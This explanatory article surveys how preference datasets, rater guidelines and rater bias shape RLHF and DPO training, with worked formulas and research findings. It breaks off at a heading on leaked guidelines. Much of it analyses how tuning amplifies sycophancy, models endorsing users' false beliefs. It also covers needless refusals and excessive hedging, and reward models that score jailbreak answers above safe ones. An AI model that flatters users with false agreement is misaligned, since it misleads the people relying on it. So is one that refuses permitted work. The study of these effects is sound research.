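# How rater guidelines, coverage and rater bias in preference datasets shape what language models learn to prefer

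## How preference datasets are made and how models learn from them

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, pairs of responses to those prompts, and labels that record which response in each pair someone judged better. Developers of large language models use these datasets to shape how a model answers. A model is first trained to predict the next word across a vast body of text, and at that stage it makes a poor assistant. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a model completing a phrase about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model produces the right name, then rambles about executive orders, internet gambling and plant breeders' rights. Post-training turns such a model into a usable assistant. Lambert divides it into imitation of example answers, tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems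 whose answers a program can check.

Preferences matter most where no program can check the answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, whose creativity, pace and plot can't be tested automatically. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preference labels and written rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer) as the two dominant forms of supervision for this kind of work. Frontier developers still use preference labels. For example, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" in the training corpus.

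If the people who judge the responses, called raters, share a habit such as favouring long answers, the tuned model tends to pick it up. The labels give the model no guidance on questions that no pair in the dataset covers.

### One record from start to finish

The dataset that Wang and colleagues built at the chip company NVIDIA is a good example because they published it with the rater guidelines, the written instructions on how to judge.

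Each record starts with a prompt. The team took prompts on general and scientific topics from WildChat-1M, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations. Prompts on coding and in languages other than English came from ShareGPT, a smaller collection that ChatGPT users had volunteered before April 2023. The team balanced the selection by topic, complexity and language, and removed potentially unsafe material, including profanity, illegal content and personal information. Two different models, drawn from 17 that were popular in August 2024, then answered each prompt.

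Three to five raters independently scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and wrote a sentence or two to justify the choice. They could also mark both responses as invalid. Under the guidelines, raters of multilingual work were to penalise answers in the wrong language, and raters of code were to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established style. Raters could search the internet but could not use a language model. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part.

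The raters' scores for each pair must then be combined into one piece of training data, a step called aggregation. Wang and colleagues keep the three scores that agree most, average them and round to the nearest whole number. If four raters give a pair 2, 2, 1 and −2, the pair enters the dataset as a 2. The fourth rater's opposite view is lost, whether she misread the question or caught an error that the others missed. The team also discards a pair if the three remaining scores lie more than two points apart, and leaves pairs that average out to a tie out of reward-model training. Agreement in the finished dataset of 40,476 records is high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the team credits that partly to the filtering, which removes disagreement.

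Other projects differ in the details. Commercial buyers usually negotiate the guidelines with a data vendor, and Lambert describes the resulting documents as intricate and full of corner cases and priorities. Many projects collect scores on a fine scale and then reduce them to two labels, "chosen" and "rejected". "Chosen" means only that a response was judged better than the one alternative shown, and both responses may be wrong.

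### Where bias can enter

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the making of a record as a product of three probabilities:

P(record) = P(prompt) × P(response pair | prompt) × P(label | prompt, response pair)

The vertical bar means "given". Coverage, meaning which prompts and which differences between responses a dataset contains, affects the prompt and response terms. Guidelines and raters affect the label term. NVIDIA's decision to drop unsafe prompts changed the prompt term, and its dataset has few if any judgments on how to answer them. Its choice of 17 models changed the response term, and its request to penalise answers in the wrong language changed the label term.

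The terms are distinct in theory but can be hard to tell apart in a finished dataset. Scores in NVIDIA's general, science and code subsets cluster near −2 and 2, while those in the multilingual subset cluster near zero. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first concerns the label term. A different vendor supplied the multilingual raters, and the vendor for the other subsets may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts. The second concerns the other two terms, and is that the multilingual prompts were older and easier, so the two responses were closer in quality. The code prompts also came from the older ShareGPT collection and still drew strong verdicts, which slightly favours the vendor explanation, though code differs from ordinary conversation in many other ways.

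The formula also explains why raters cannot fill some gaps in a dataset. Movva and colleagues give the example of secular versus traditional values. If a dataset had thousands of prompts about family, religion and work, but both responses in every pair were secular, the labels could not record raters' views on those values, however strong, because raters could only pick secular responses. Better guidelines or a more varied group of raters would not help. Movva and colleagues call a feature that differs between paired responses a measurable preference. A feature that predicts which response raters chose is an expressed preference. If many pairs set a secular response against a traditional one, and raters picked the secular one 70% of the time, the dataset would express a preference for secular answers.

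A preference dataset can record only preferences about the ways its responses differ, and those differences depend largely on how developers sample the responses. Answers drawn at random from many models may differ mostly in tone and willingness to answer, while a single model instructed to vary its values produces answers that differ in substance.

### From labels to a tuned model

Training needs a number for each response, and a label is only a choice between two. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a score and that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

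P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score of A minus the score of B

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. For any other percentage, the score difference is the natural logarithm of the odds. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the difference is ln 1.5, about 0.41. Adding ten to every score doesn't change the predicted percentages. Differences also add up, so if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the model implies that A beats C about 69% of the time, though real raters may not follow this pattern. Because each response has one score, the formula doesn't account for who is judging. It assigns the same difference of 0.41 whether all the raters are mildly unsure or 60% are certain that A is better and 40% are certain that B is.

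A reward model is a language model that developers have altered to output a single score instead of text. They run it on a prompt with the chosen response and again with the rejected one, then adjust its weights to reduce the loss ln(1 + e^(−d)), where d is now the chosen score minus the rejected score. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points, and 2.13 when the rejected response leads by two points. After many such adjustments, the model can score responses that no rater has read. It relies on whatever features correlated with being chosen in the data, and as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause the raters' choices.

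Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the reward model as a stand-in for the raters. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model's probabilities towards high-scoring text. Pushed too far, this leads to text unlike anything the reward model learned from, where its scores mean little. Developers therefore maximise the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the base policy, which is the model as it stood before preference training, seen as a probability distribution over responses. The penalty is a constant, β, times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. This objective has an exact ideal solution:

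P(response after tuning) ∝ P(response under the base policy) × e^(score / β)

Training raises or lowers each response's original probability according to its score, and a smaller β gives the scores more weight. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove when this reweighting makes an unwanted behavior more common.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, aims for the same solution without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged the formula. If tuning reweights the base policy by score, the score must equal β times the logarithm of the response's new probability divided by its old one, plus a term that is the same for every response to a given prompt. That second term cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Developers can therefore use the first term in place of the score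 in the reward-model loss and train the language model directly on the labels. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

RLHF and DPO share an ideal solution but use the dataset differently. In RLHF, the reward model scores newly generated responses, including kinds that appear in no pair. Standard DPO computes its loss only on the pairs in the dataset. Lambert describes a side effect of this in which the probability of the chosen response can fall too, but more slowly than that of the rejected one. Because probabilities sum to one, the probability that both responses lose has to go to text that no rater compared.

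### Random error and systematic tilt

Raters sometimes misread a question, click the wrong button or lose patience at the end of a shift. If these errors have no common direction, collecting more labels reduces their effect. When the true split between two responses is even, the share of labels favouring response A will typically differ from 50% by about five percentage points with 100 labels and half a point with 10,000. No project collects 10,000 labels on one pair, but a reward model learns from many pairs that share a feature, and the same arithmetic applies to their combined labels.

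Random error pulls every preference towards 50%. If a quarter of the labels are replaced with coin flips, a 60% preference becomes 57.5%, and the score difference falls from 0.41 to about 0.30, but the same response still scores higher. Experiments in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) are consistent with this. With a quarter of the labels randomly corrupted, reward models picked the better response 80.4% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test where guessing scores 50%, compared with 84.3% with clean labels.

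A systematic bias is one that many raters share, and collecting more labels does not remove it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through a case in which stress on the job changes what raters reward. If a fifth of the labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to pick a certain kind of response, the overall preference for that kind of response rises by three points, say from 50% to 53%, and the score difference rises from zero to about 0.12. A million more labels collected in the same way would only make the 53% estimate more precise. The figures are illustrative, and the effect of strain on preference labels remains a hypothesis, but the same arithmetic applies to any shared bias. A difference of 0.12 is small for one pair, but across a whole class of prompts it consistently rewards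 one style of answer.

Raters who work in similar conditions also tend to make similar errors, which makes a tilt harder to measure. In another illustration from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of raters in the same group. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters, so the estimate of the tilt is far less certain, although the tilt itself is the same size.

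A shared tilt in raters' judgements can be desirable. Wang and colleagues deliberately created one when they asked raters to penalise answers in the wrong language. The loss function treats intended and unintended tilts the same way. Shapira and colleagues accordingly describe a systematic tilt in a learned reward as a "statistical footprint" of the feedback. People have to find the tilt and then decide whether they want it.

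### When the rater is a model

Models now supply many of the labels. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. He notes, however, that the mix of human and model labels used for the latest commercial models is not public. Two well-known datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the rater.

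When a model does the labeling, written principles take the place of rater guidelines. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes how to train a harmless assistant using a short list of principles instead of human labels for harms. A model receives a prompt, two responses and a principle, and picks the response that fits the principle better. Rubrics extend this idea by giving each prompt its own criteria, which a model often drafts too. In the formula from Movva and colleagues, principles and rubrics belong to the label term. A badly worded principle can bias the labels, just as a badly worded guideline can.

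As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have the reverse. The claim about models is easy to accept, because when one model labels a million pairs, its biases affect all of them. Wang and colleagues note, for example, that GPT-4 prefers its own responses and those of models trained to answer like it. The claim about people is less certain, because thousands of raters who work from the same guidelines can also share a bias.

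## Formal results on how biased labels change a model

If raters prefer one kind of answer 60% of the time, a tuned model might give that kind of answer 60% of the time, almost always, or less often than before tuning. The outcome depends on how hard the developer optimises and on what else the labels contain. Shapira and colleagues give the fullest mathematical account. They study sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief, as when a user guesses that muscle turns into fat without exercise and the model confirms it. Their results on optimisation hold for any property of a response, such as length or a cheerful tone.

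### How scores change behaviour

Suppose that the reward model is finished and its scores are fixed. In the notation of Shapira and colleagues, the formula for the ideal tuned model is then:

P(response after tuning) = P(response under the base policy) × e^(β × score) / Z

The exponential term is the response's weight, and Z is the average weight across the base policy's responses. Here β is the strength of optimisation, which is one divided by the drift penalty that β usually stands for. A large β therefore pushes the model harder towards high scores, and a β of 5 corresponds to a penalty of 0.2.

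Theorem 1 gives the exact change in how often a behaviour appears:

change = Cov(behaviour, e^(β × score)) / Z

Cov is the covariance over the base policy's responses, and it is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when the responses that show it tend to carry larger weights. This follows because the tuned model's average of any quantity is the base policy's average with each response reweighted, and subtracting the original average leaves a covariance. A behaviour can become more common even if the reward model does not score it directly. For example, if agreeing answers happen to be warmer and the reward model favours warmth, agreement will become more common.

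When a response either shows the behaviour or doesn't, the formula becomes

change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of base-policy responses that show the behaviour, m₁ is their average weight, and m₀ is the average weight of the rest.

Weights are hard to reason about because they are exponential in the score. Under weak optimisation, though, e^(β × score) is close to 1 + β × score, so the scores can replace the weights. Theorem 2 uses this approximation to show that if agreeing answers to a prompt have a higher mean score than correcting ones, a small enough amount of tuning makes agreement more common.

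### How labels create the score gap

The gap in mean scores comes from the labels on mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them, because only these pairs reveal whether raters prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response over all mixed pairs. Theorem 4 states that if the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly and data is unlimited, this average has the same sign as the gap in mean scores. The proof shows that the two are equal.

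This kind of bias is towards the view expressed in the prompt, rather than towards a fixed side of a debate. A dataset with equal numbers of prompts from each side can therefore still teach a model to agree with whoever is asking.

In a simple case, raters choose the agreeing answer in 60% of mixed pairs, the base policy agrees half the time, and the answers within each group are equally good. The score gap is ln 1.5, or 0.405, and tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. At β = 1 the odds rise from 1 to 1.5, so the model agrees 60% of the time, which matches the raters' rate. At β = 5 the odds rise to 7.6 and the model agrees about 88% of the time, even if no rater had a strong preference.

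Aggregating labels by majority vote, which *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes as the standard method, can widen the score gap. If three raters judge each pair independently, and each has a 60% chance of picking the agreeing answer, the majority picks it 64.8% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). The score gap then grows to 0.610, and at β = 5 the model agrees about 95.5% of the time.

| Optimisation strength β | One label per pair | Majority of three |
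|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 64.8% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 95.5% |
| 10 | 98.3% | 99.8% |

A majority vote removes random errors but strengthens a bias the raters share. The size of the effect depends on how independent the raters are. If all three always gave the same verdict on a given pair, the vote would change nothing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk similarly point out that quality checks based on agreement between raters, which are common, don't catch a shared bias.

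The factor p × (1 − p) makes the increase smaller when the base policy rarely agrees with a false claim, as is the case when it assigns high probability to the correct answer. If the base policy in the example agreed 1% of the time instead of 50%, tuning at β = 5 would raise that to about 7%. This is a rise of six percentage points instead of 38, but it is still a sevenfold increase in errors.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops tuning from increasing agreement with false claims. It subtracts ln(m₁/m₀)/β from the score of every agreeing response to a prompt that contains a false claim, whenever that number is positive. In the 60:40 example the penalty is 0.405, which equals the score gap that the raters created. Among models that agree no more often than the base policy, the corrected one is closest to the ordinary tuned model. The correction needs a reliable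 automatic detector of agreement, and Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training.

### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without changing the language model at all. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Theorem 3 covers this case:

change = N × Cov(behaviour, U^(N−1))

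U is the response's rank, measured as the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher. A larger N shifts the choice towards the top of the ranking, as a larger β does in tuning.

Because only the ranking of scores matters, a small bias can have a large effect. In the 60:40 example, every agreeing answer scores slightly above every correcting one, so the system returns a correction only if all N answers are corrections. It agrees 75% of the time with two samples and 97% with five. A 51:49 split would give the same figures. In practice, scores vary widely within each group and the groups overlap, so a small gap has much less effect.

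### Why DPO has the same target

DPO gives the same figure in the worked example. Its loss is lowest when the implied preference matches the 60% in the labels. In DPO, the drift penalty times the change in log-odds between the two kinds of answer takes the place of the score gap, so this product must equal 0.405. With a penalty of 0.2, the log-odds rise by 2.03, which multiplies the odds by 7.6, and the model agrees 88% of the time.

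Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a fixed amount for each prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same tuned model. They also prove that every family of reward functions related in this way includes one implied by some language model. A language model trained directly on the labels, without a separate reward model, can therefore learn anything the Bradley-Terry model could have learned from them, including any bias.

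*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) specifies when the two methods reach equally good results. The reward model must be able to represent the true scores, the language model must be able to represent the ideal policy, and both must reach the exact optimum in training on unlimited data.

### A test on public reward models

To test whether real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from the benchmarks TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user offered a tentative wrong guess. In others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user's position and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, trained on human labels and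 ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 responses.

Agreeing responses had a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Although corrections scored higher on most prompts, tuning acts on each prompt separately, so a model can become more accurate on one question and more sycophantic on another.

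To test whether the sign of the gap predicted behaviour, the researchers split the prompts by sign and applied best-of-N sampling to answers from a different language model. As N grew, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. A publicly available model tuned with RLHF was also more sycophantic across all the prompts than the version it started from.

The sign test is good evidence for the mechanism, since the gap came from one model's answers and the behaviour from another's. The 30 to 40% figure is weaker evidence because instructions to support the user may produce a more encouraging or less hedged style, which reward models may favour regardless of content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. The reward models they tested are also much smaller than many in deployed systems.

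### Groups that disagree

Because each response has a single score, the 60:40 example could equally describe two groups of raters with opposite views. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater was or which instructions they had. They prove that, if data is unlimited and every pair is equally likely to be compared, training on pooled labels ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average share of wins against the others.

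Suppose 60% of raters like brevity and rank a short answer above a medium one and a medium one above a long one. The other 40% want an explanation and rank medium first, long second and short last. The short answer beats each alternative 60% of the time. The medium answer wins 40% of its comparisons with the short one and all of those with the long one, for an average of 70%. The reward model gives the medium answer the top score, even though most raters like the short answer best.

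That may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks the medium answer last. But the compromise depends on the dataset including the long answer. If the dataset contained only short and medium answers, raters with the same opinions would produce a reward model that favours the short one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also rewards strategic voting. If a little over a third of the brevity group falsely claimed to prefer long answers to medium ones, the medium answer's average would drop below 60% and the short answer would win. Paid raters may have little reason to do this, but people who expect to use the model or want to influence it might.

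A more serious problem is that pooled labels show how many people prefer something but only weakly reflect how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and would find it slightly more convenient to see something else, while some poorer students would never learn how they could afford college without this information. Mentioning the grant then scores ln 4, or 1.39, lower than leaving it out. A model that mentioned it half the time before tuning would do so 20% of the time at β = 1 and 0.1% of the time at β = 5.

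Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when hidden context is present, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many are collected. They add that giving less weight to extreme preferences is sometimes useful, because a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

Rater guidelines can act as hidden context too. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful and honest response in half of the pairs and the more harmless response in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give a harmful answer.

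| Labels used for training | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Accuracy at judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled reward model kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness but scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks. This happened because the model had no information about which set of guidelines applied to a given label, not because either set was at fault.

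### How much pooling can cost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the harm from pooling by dividing the highest average benefit that any permitted model could give its users by the average benefit that the trained model gives them. Distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all possible populations of users. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that some population could get only a third of the average benefit that was possible.

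In the analysis by Gölz and colleagues, each user values each response between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley-Terry model. How reliably users pick the response they value more depends on a number s, which the paper calls β but which is unrelated to optimisation or the drift penalty. At s = 5, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

If each user supplies one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

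(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

which is about 2.5 at s = 5. The proof relies on populations whose labels hide the best response. Suppose that a fifth of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. At s = 5, A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the minority nearly always picks it and the majority is close to indifferent. Every other comparison is also an even split. Response A gives an average benefit of 0.20 and the others give 0.08, yet nothing in the labels distinguishes them.

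Training methods differ in how close they come to this limit. Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative to RLHF that doesn't use scores. It looks for a policy whose responses users would prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any other policy within the drift limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning always achieves the best possible guarantee. RLHF does worse, and in their setting DPO is equivalent to RLHF. RLHF's distortion grows at least in proportion to s and at most with the square of s when drift is unlimited, but it can grow exponentially when drift is limited.

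The exponential case involves three responses. Nearly everyone loves C, and it appears in most comparisons, but the base policy hardly ever produces it. Most people find A slightly useful and B useless, while a tiny minority loves B. Both A and B usually lose to C, but the minority's votes give B a few more wins than A, so the reward model scores B higher. Tuning can't make C common without moving the model too far from the base policy, so the choice is effectively between A and B, and tuning favors B. The reward model ranked them wrongly because its training data mostly compared A and B with C and hardly ever with each other.

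These results are worst cases, and they don't show how much ordinary users lose. The exponential result also requires a dataset whose responses differ sharply from the base policy's, a condition developers come closer to meeting when they train on other models' answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the responses come from the base policy itself.

### When the predictions fail

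Under idealised conditions, the choice between RLHF and DPO makes no difference because they share a target, and the average tilt is enough to predict the result, as in the 60:40 example. Neither conclusion is guaranteed without those conditions.

The mean score gap predicts the direction of change only under weak optimisation. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while correcting answers usually score 0 but occasionally score very high. Suppose that 1% of corrections score 3, the rest score 0, and the base policy agrees half the time. The mean gap strongly favours agreement, and at β = 1 the model agrees 70% of the time. As optimisation strengthens, agreement falls to 60% at β = 2 and 20% at β = 3, where the few high-scoring corrections receive most of the weight. Conversely, a few very high-scoring sycophantic answers can make a model more sycophantic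 under strong optimisation, even if weaker optimisation had made it less so.

Rare but strong preferences in the labels can also reverse the average reward gap between agreeing answers and corrections. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, but the other 10% endorse something so dangerous that they win only 1% of the time. Raters still pick agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, yet the average log-odds is about −0.09, and weak tuning reduces agreement. Stronger tuning undoes this reduction, in this example once β passes about 0.1. At β = 1 the model agrees 57% of the time, because tuning has almost eliminated the dangerous answers and is promoting the ordinary sycophantic ones. An audit based only on average scores would miss this increase in sycophancy.

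Real raters' preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses in which the average log-odds favours agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model favours correction by 0.07. Their Theorem 5 gives conditions under which the reward model must favour the same side as the labels. If every preference probability, real and predicted, lies between 10% and 90%, an average log-odds tilt of 0.405 guarantees a reward gap in the same direction as long as the reward model's average error on mixed pairs is below 3.6 percentage points.

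DPO's equivalence with RLHF assumes that a language model can set the probability of every response independently. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so raising one probability changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can therefore make a model worse even with unlimited, perfectly clean labels.

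Their example has responses A, B and C with true scores of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single adjustable parameter. All three responses start out equally likely, and raising the parameter makes A more likely and B less likely. Nearly all the comparisons in the dataset are between A and C. Raters prefer A to C 73% of the time, so DPO raises the parameter to match. With a drift penalty of 10, this lowers the probability of B, the best response, from 33% to 30% and the average score from 2 to 1.97. If the dataset compared all three pairs equally often, DPO would move the parameter the other way. RLHF avoids this problem as long as its reward model learns all three scores, because it then optimizes the average score directly.

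RLHF isn't always better than DPO. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF does at least as well when the language model is the limiting factor, and that DPO does at least as well when the reward model is. If both models fall short, either method can do better. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and finds that DPO shifts probability towards responses that are more common among the chosen than the rejected. The model DPO produces therefore depends on which responses the dataset contains, and it can be very different from the one RLHF produces.

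With limited data, the methods differ even when both models are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues study a task in which preferences depend on only k of d possible features. With n labels, a suitably designed reward model can reduce its error to around k × ln(d)/n, while DPO's error is at least on the order of d/n. For 10 relevant features out of 10,000, these are roughly 92/n and 10,000/n, ignoring constants. A bias towards agreement or length involves very few features. If this result carries over to real models, a reward model could learn such a bias, or a simple and desirable preference, from far fewer labels than DPO would need.

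### Raters who write their own prompts

None of these results explains why raters would prefer agreement with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons. A rater may find the agreeing answer kinder or more supportive without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same misconception and choose the answer that matches it. People who judge replies to their own prompts are especially likely to share the beliefs in those prompts, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that such raters produce more sycophantic reward models than independent raters do.

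*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence by measuring how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, where raters chose as if they had written the request, the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers to their own prompts, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values.

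These totals include cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. For moral and interpersonal claims that were invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The large gap in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, the models that answered them and the instructions to raters, so authorship may not be the cause. A direct test would show the same pairs of responses to the people who wrote the prompts and to other people.

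## What raters have been told and how they were chosen

In March and April 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a paper on training an assistant from human preference labels. OpenAI gave its raters written definitions and examples, while Anthropic largely let its raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Some public guidelines have since become much more detailed, but the instructions that the largest AI companies now give raters become public mostly through leaks.

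### Which quality comes first

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. The researchers wanted responses to be helpful, truthful and harmless. They asked raters who labelled the training data to put helpfulness to the user first, but asked raters in the final evaluation to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

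The team chose this order for training because the alternative required teaching the model to refuse some requests. Acceptable risk varies between applications, and a model that learns to refuse may also refuse harmless requests, so the team left the problem for later. The reward model, and through it the tuned model, therefore learned a standard that OpenAI did not regard as final. Ouyang and colleagues write that the tuned model's greatest limitation may be that it usually follows instructions even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

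The published excerpt of the guidelines comes from the final evaluation, and it includes an exception to the ranking. Raters were to favour a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was in a high-stakes area such as therapy, legal advice or loan applications. The excerpt doesn't define "much" or "slightly". In borderline cases, raters asked themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

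In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic let raters interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit", hoping that a large, varied dataset would be worth as much as a smaller one with more checking. Raters did not have to decide which quality mattered more, because their dataset, HH-RLHF, has a separate task for each. In the harmlessness task, raters tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response, which counted as the worse one. Each conversation continued from the chosen response, so these conversations tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues concluded that this was a poor way to teach good behaviour and advised others to have raters choose the better response.

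For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues gave raters five criteria in order: overall helpfulness, correctness and completeness, clarity, length, and complexity of language. Within correctness, following the user's instructions comes before factual accuracy. Raters weigh the effect of mistakes instead of counting them. For example, a response that correctly names Spain as the winner of Euro 2024 but gets the date and city wrong beats one that names England but gets the date and city right. Overall helpfulness, the first criterion, is the vaguest. It summarises the other four and adds "any other relevant quality consideration not captured yet", which leaves raters wide discretion.

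OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, mainly ranks sources of instruction instead of qualities. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, then developers, then users. Guidelines that context can override come last. For instance, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

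It is unclear how much raters use OpenAI's *Model Spec*. In the first draft (2024), OpenAI said it intended to use the Spec as "guidelines for researchers and data labelers" in RLHF. It had not yet done so, although it had based parts of the draft on earlier RLHF documentation. The overview of the 2025 version mentions training but not raters. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers as the intended readers.

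### Refusals, length, uncertainty and politics

Wang and colleagues count an "unwarranted refusal" as a fault in correctness, but they also had raters skip any request for unsafe content or for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. The rule covers fiction too, such as a novelist's question about how a hero could build a bomb. Raters could therefore seldom penalise needless refusals on the topics where models are most likely to refuse. OpenAI's 2026 article includes an example on refusals and lecturing, in which a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. To comply with the Spec, the model must supply the plan without first raising ethical objections.

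None of these documents tells raters to prefer long answers. OpenAI wanted InstructGPT's raters to mark down "overly long or rambling answers", and the defaults in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* include being thorough but efficient. Wang and colleagues told raters to ignore length in most cases and to prefer the shorter response in a tie. If a reward model trained on such labels favours length, an explicit rule is probably not the cause, though rules that reward completeness and helpful explanation could indirectly cause this.

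Guidelines on uncertainty may have made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to know. Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to reward humility about what the model knows, and they suspect that this partly explains such hedging. They did not test this by changing the instruction.

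InstructGPT also accepted false premises. The evaluation guidelines include the question of why Hillary Clinton went to jail, and a good response must reject the premise. But when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that few training prompts contained false premises. If so, rewording the guidelines would not have fixed this gap in coverage.

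Bai and colleagues told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and raters often chose responses with web links that didn't work. On a separate test, the resulting reward model made three confident mistakes, each time preferring a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. HelpSteer3 raters, by contrast, could check facts with a search engine, and their guidelines favour a response that points out a false premise or explains that a question has no definite answer.

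The HelpSteer3 guidelines and the InstructGPT excerpt have no specific rule on politics, though InstructGPT's raters did record whether a response expressed an opinion or a moral judgement. Two companies can both aim for neutrality and still want different answers to the same question. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a model that is objective by default and willing to explore any topic from any perspective. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, also described its aim as neutrality. Business Insider reported in 2025 that workers on xAI's "political neutrality" project were told to train Grok to look out for creeping political correctness, including unprompted use of terms such as LGBTQ+. They were also told to encourage openness to unproven ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories.

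### Leaked guidelines

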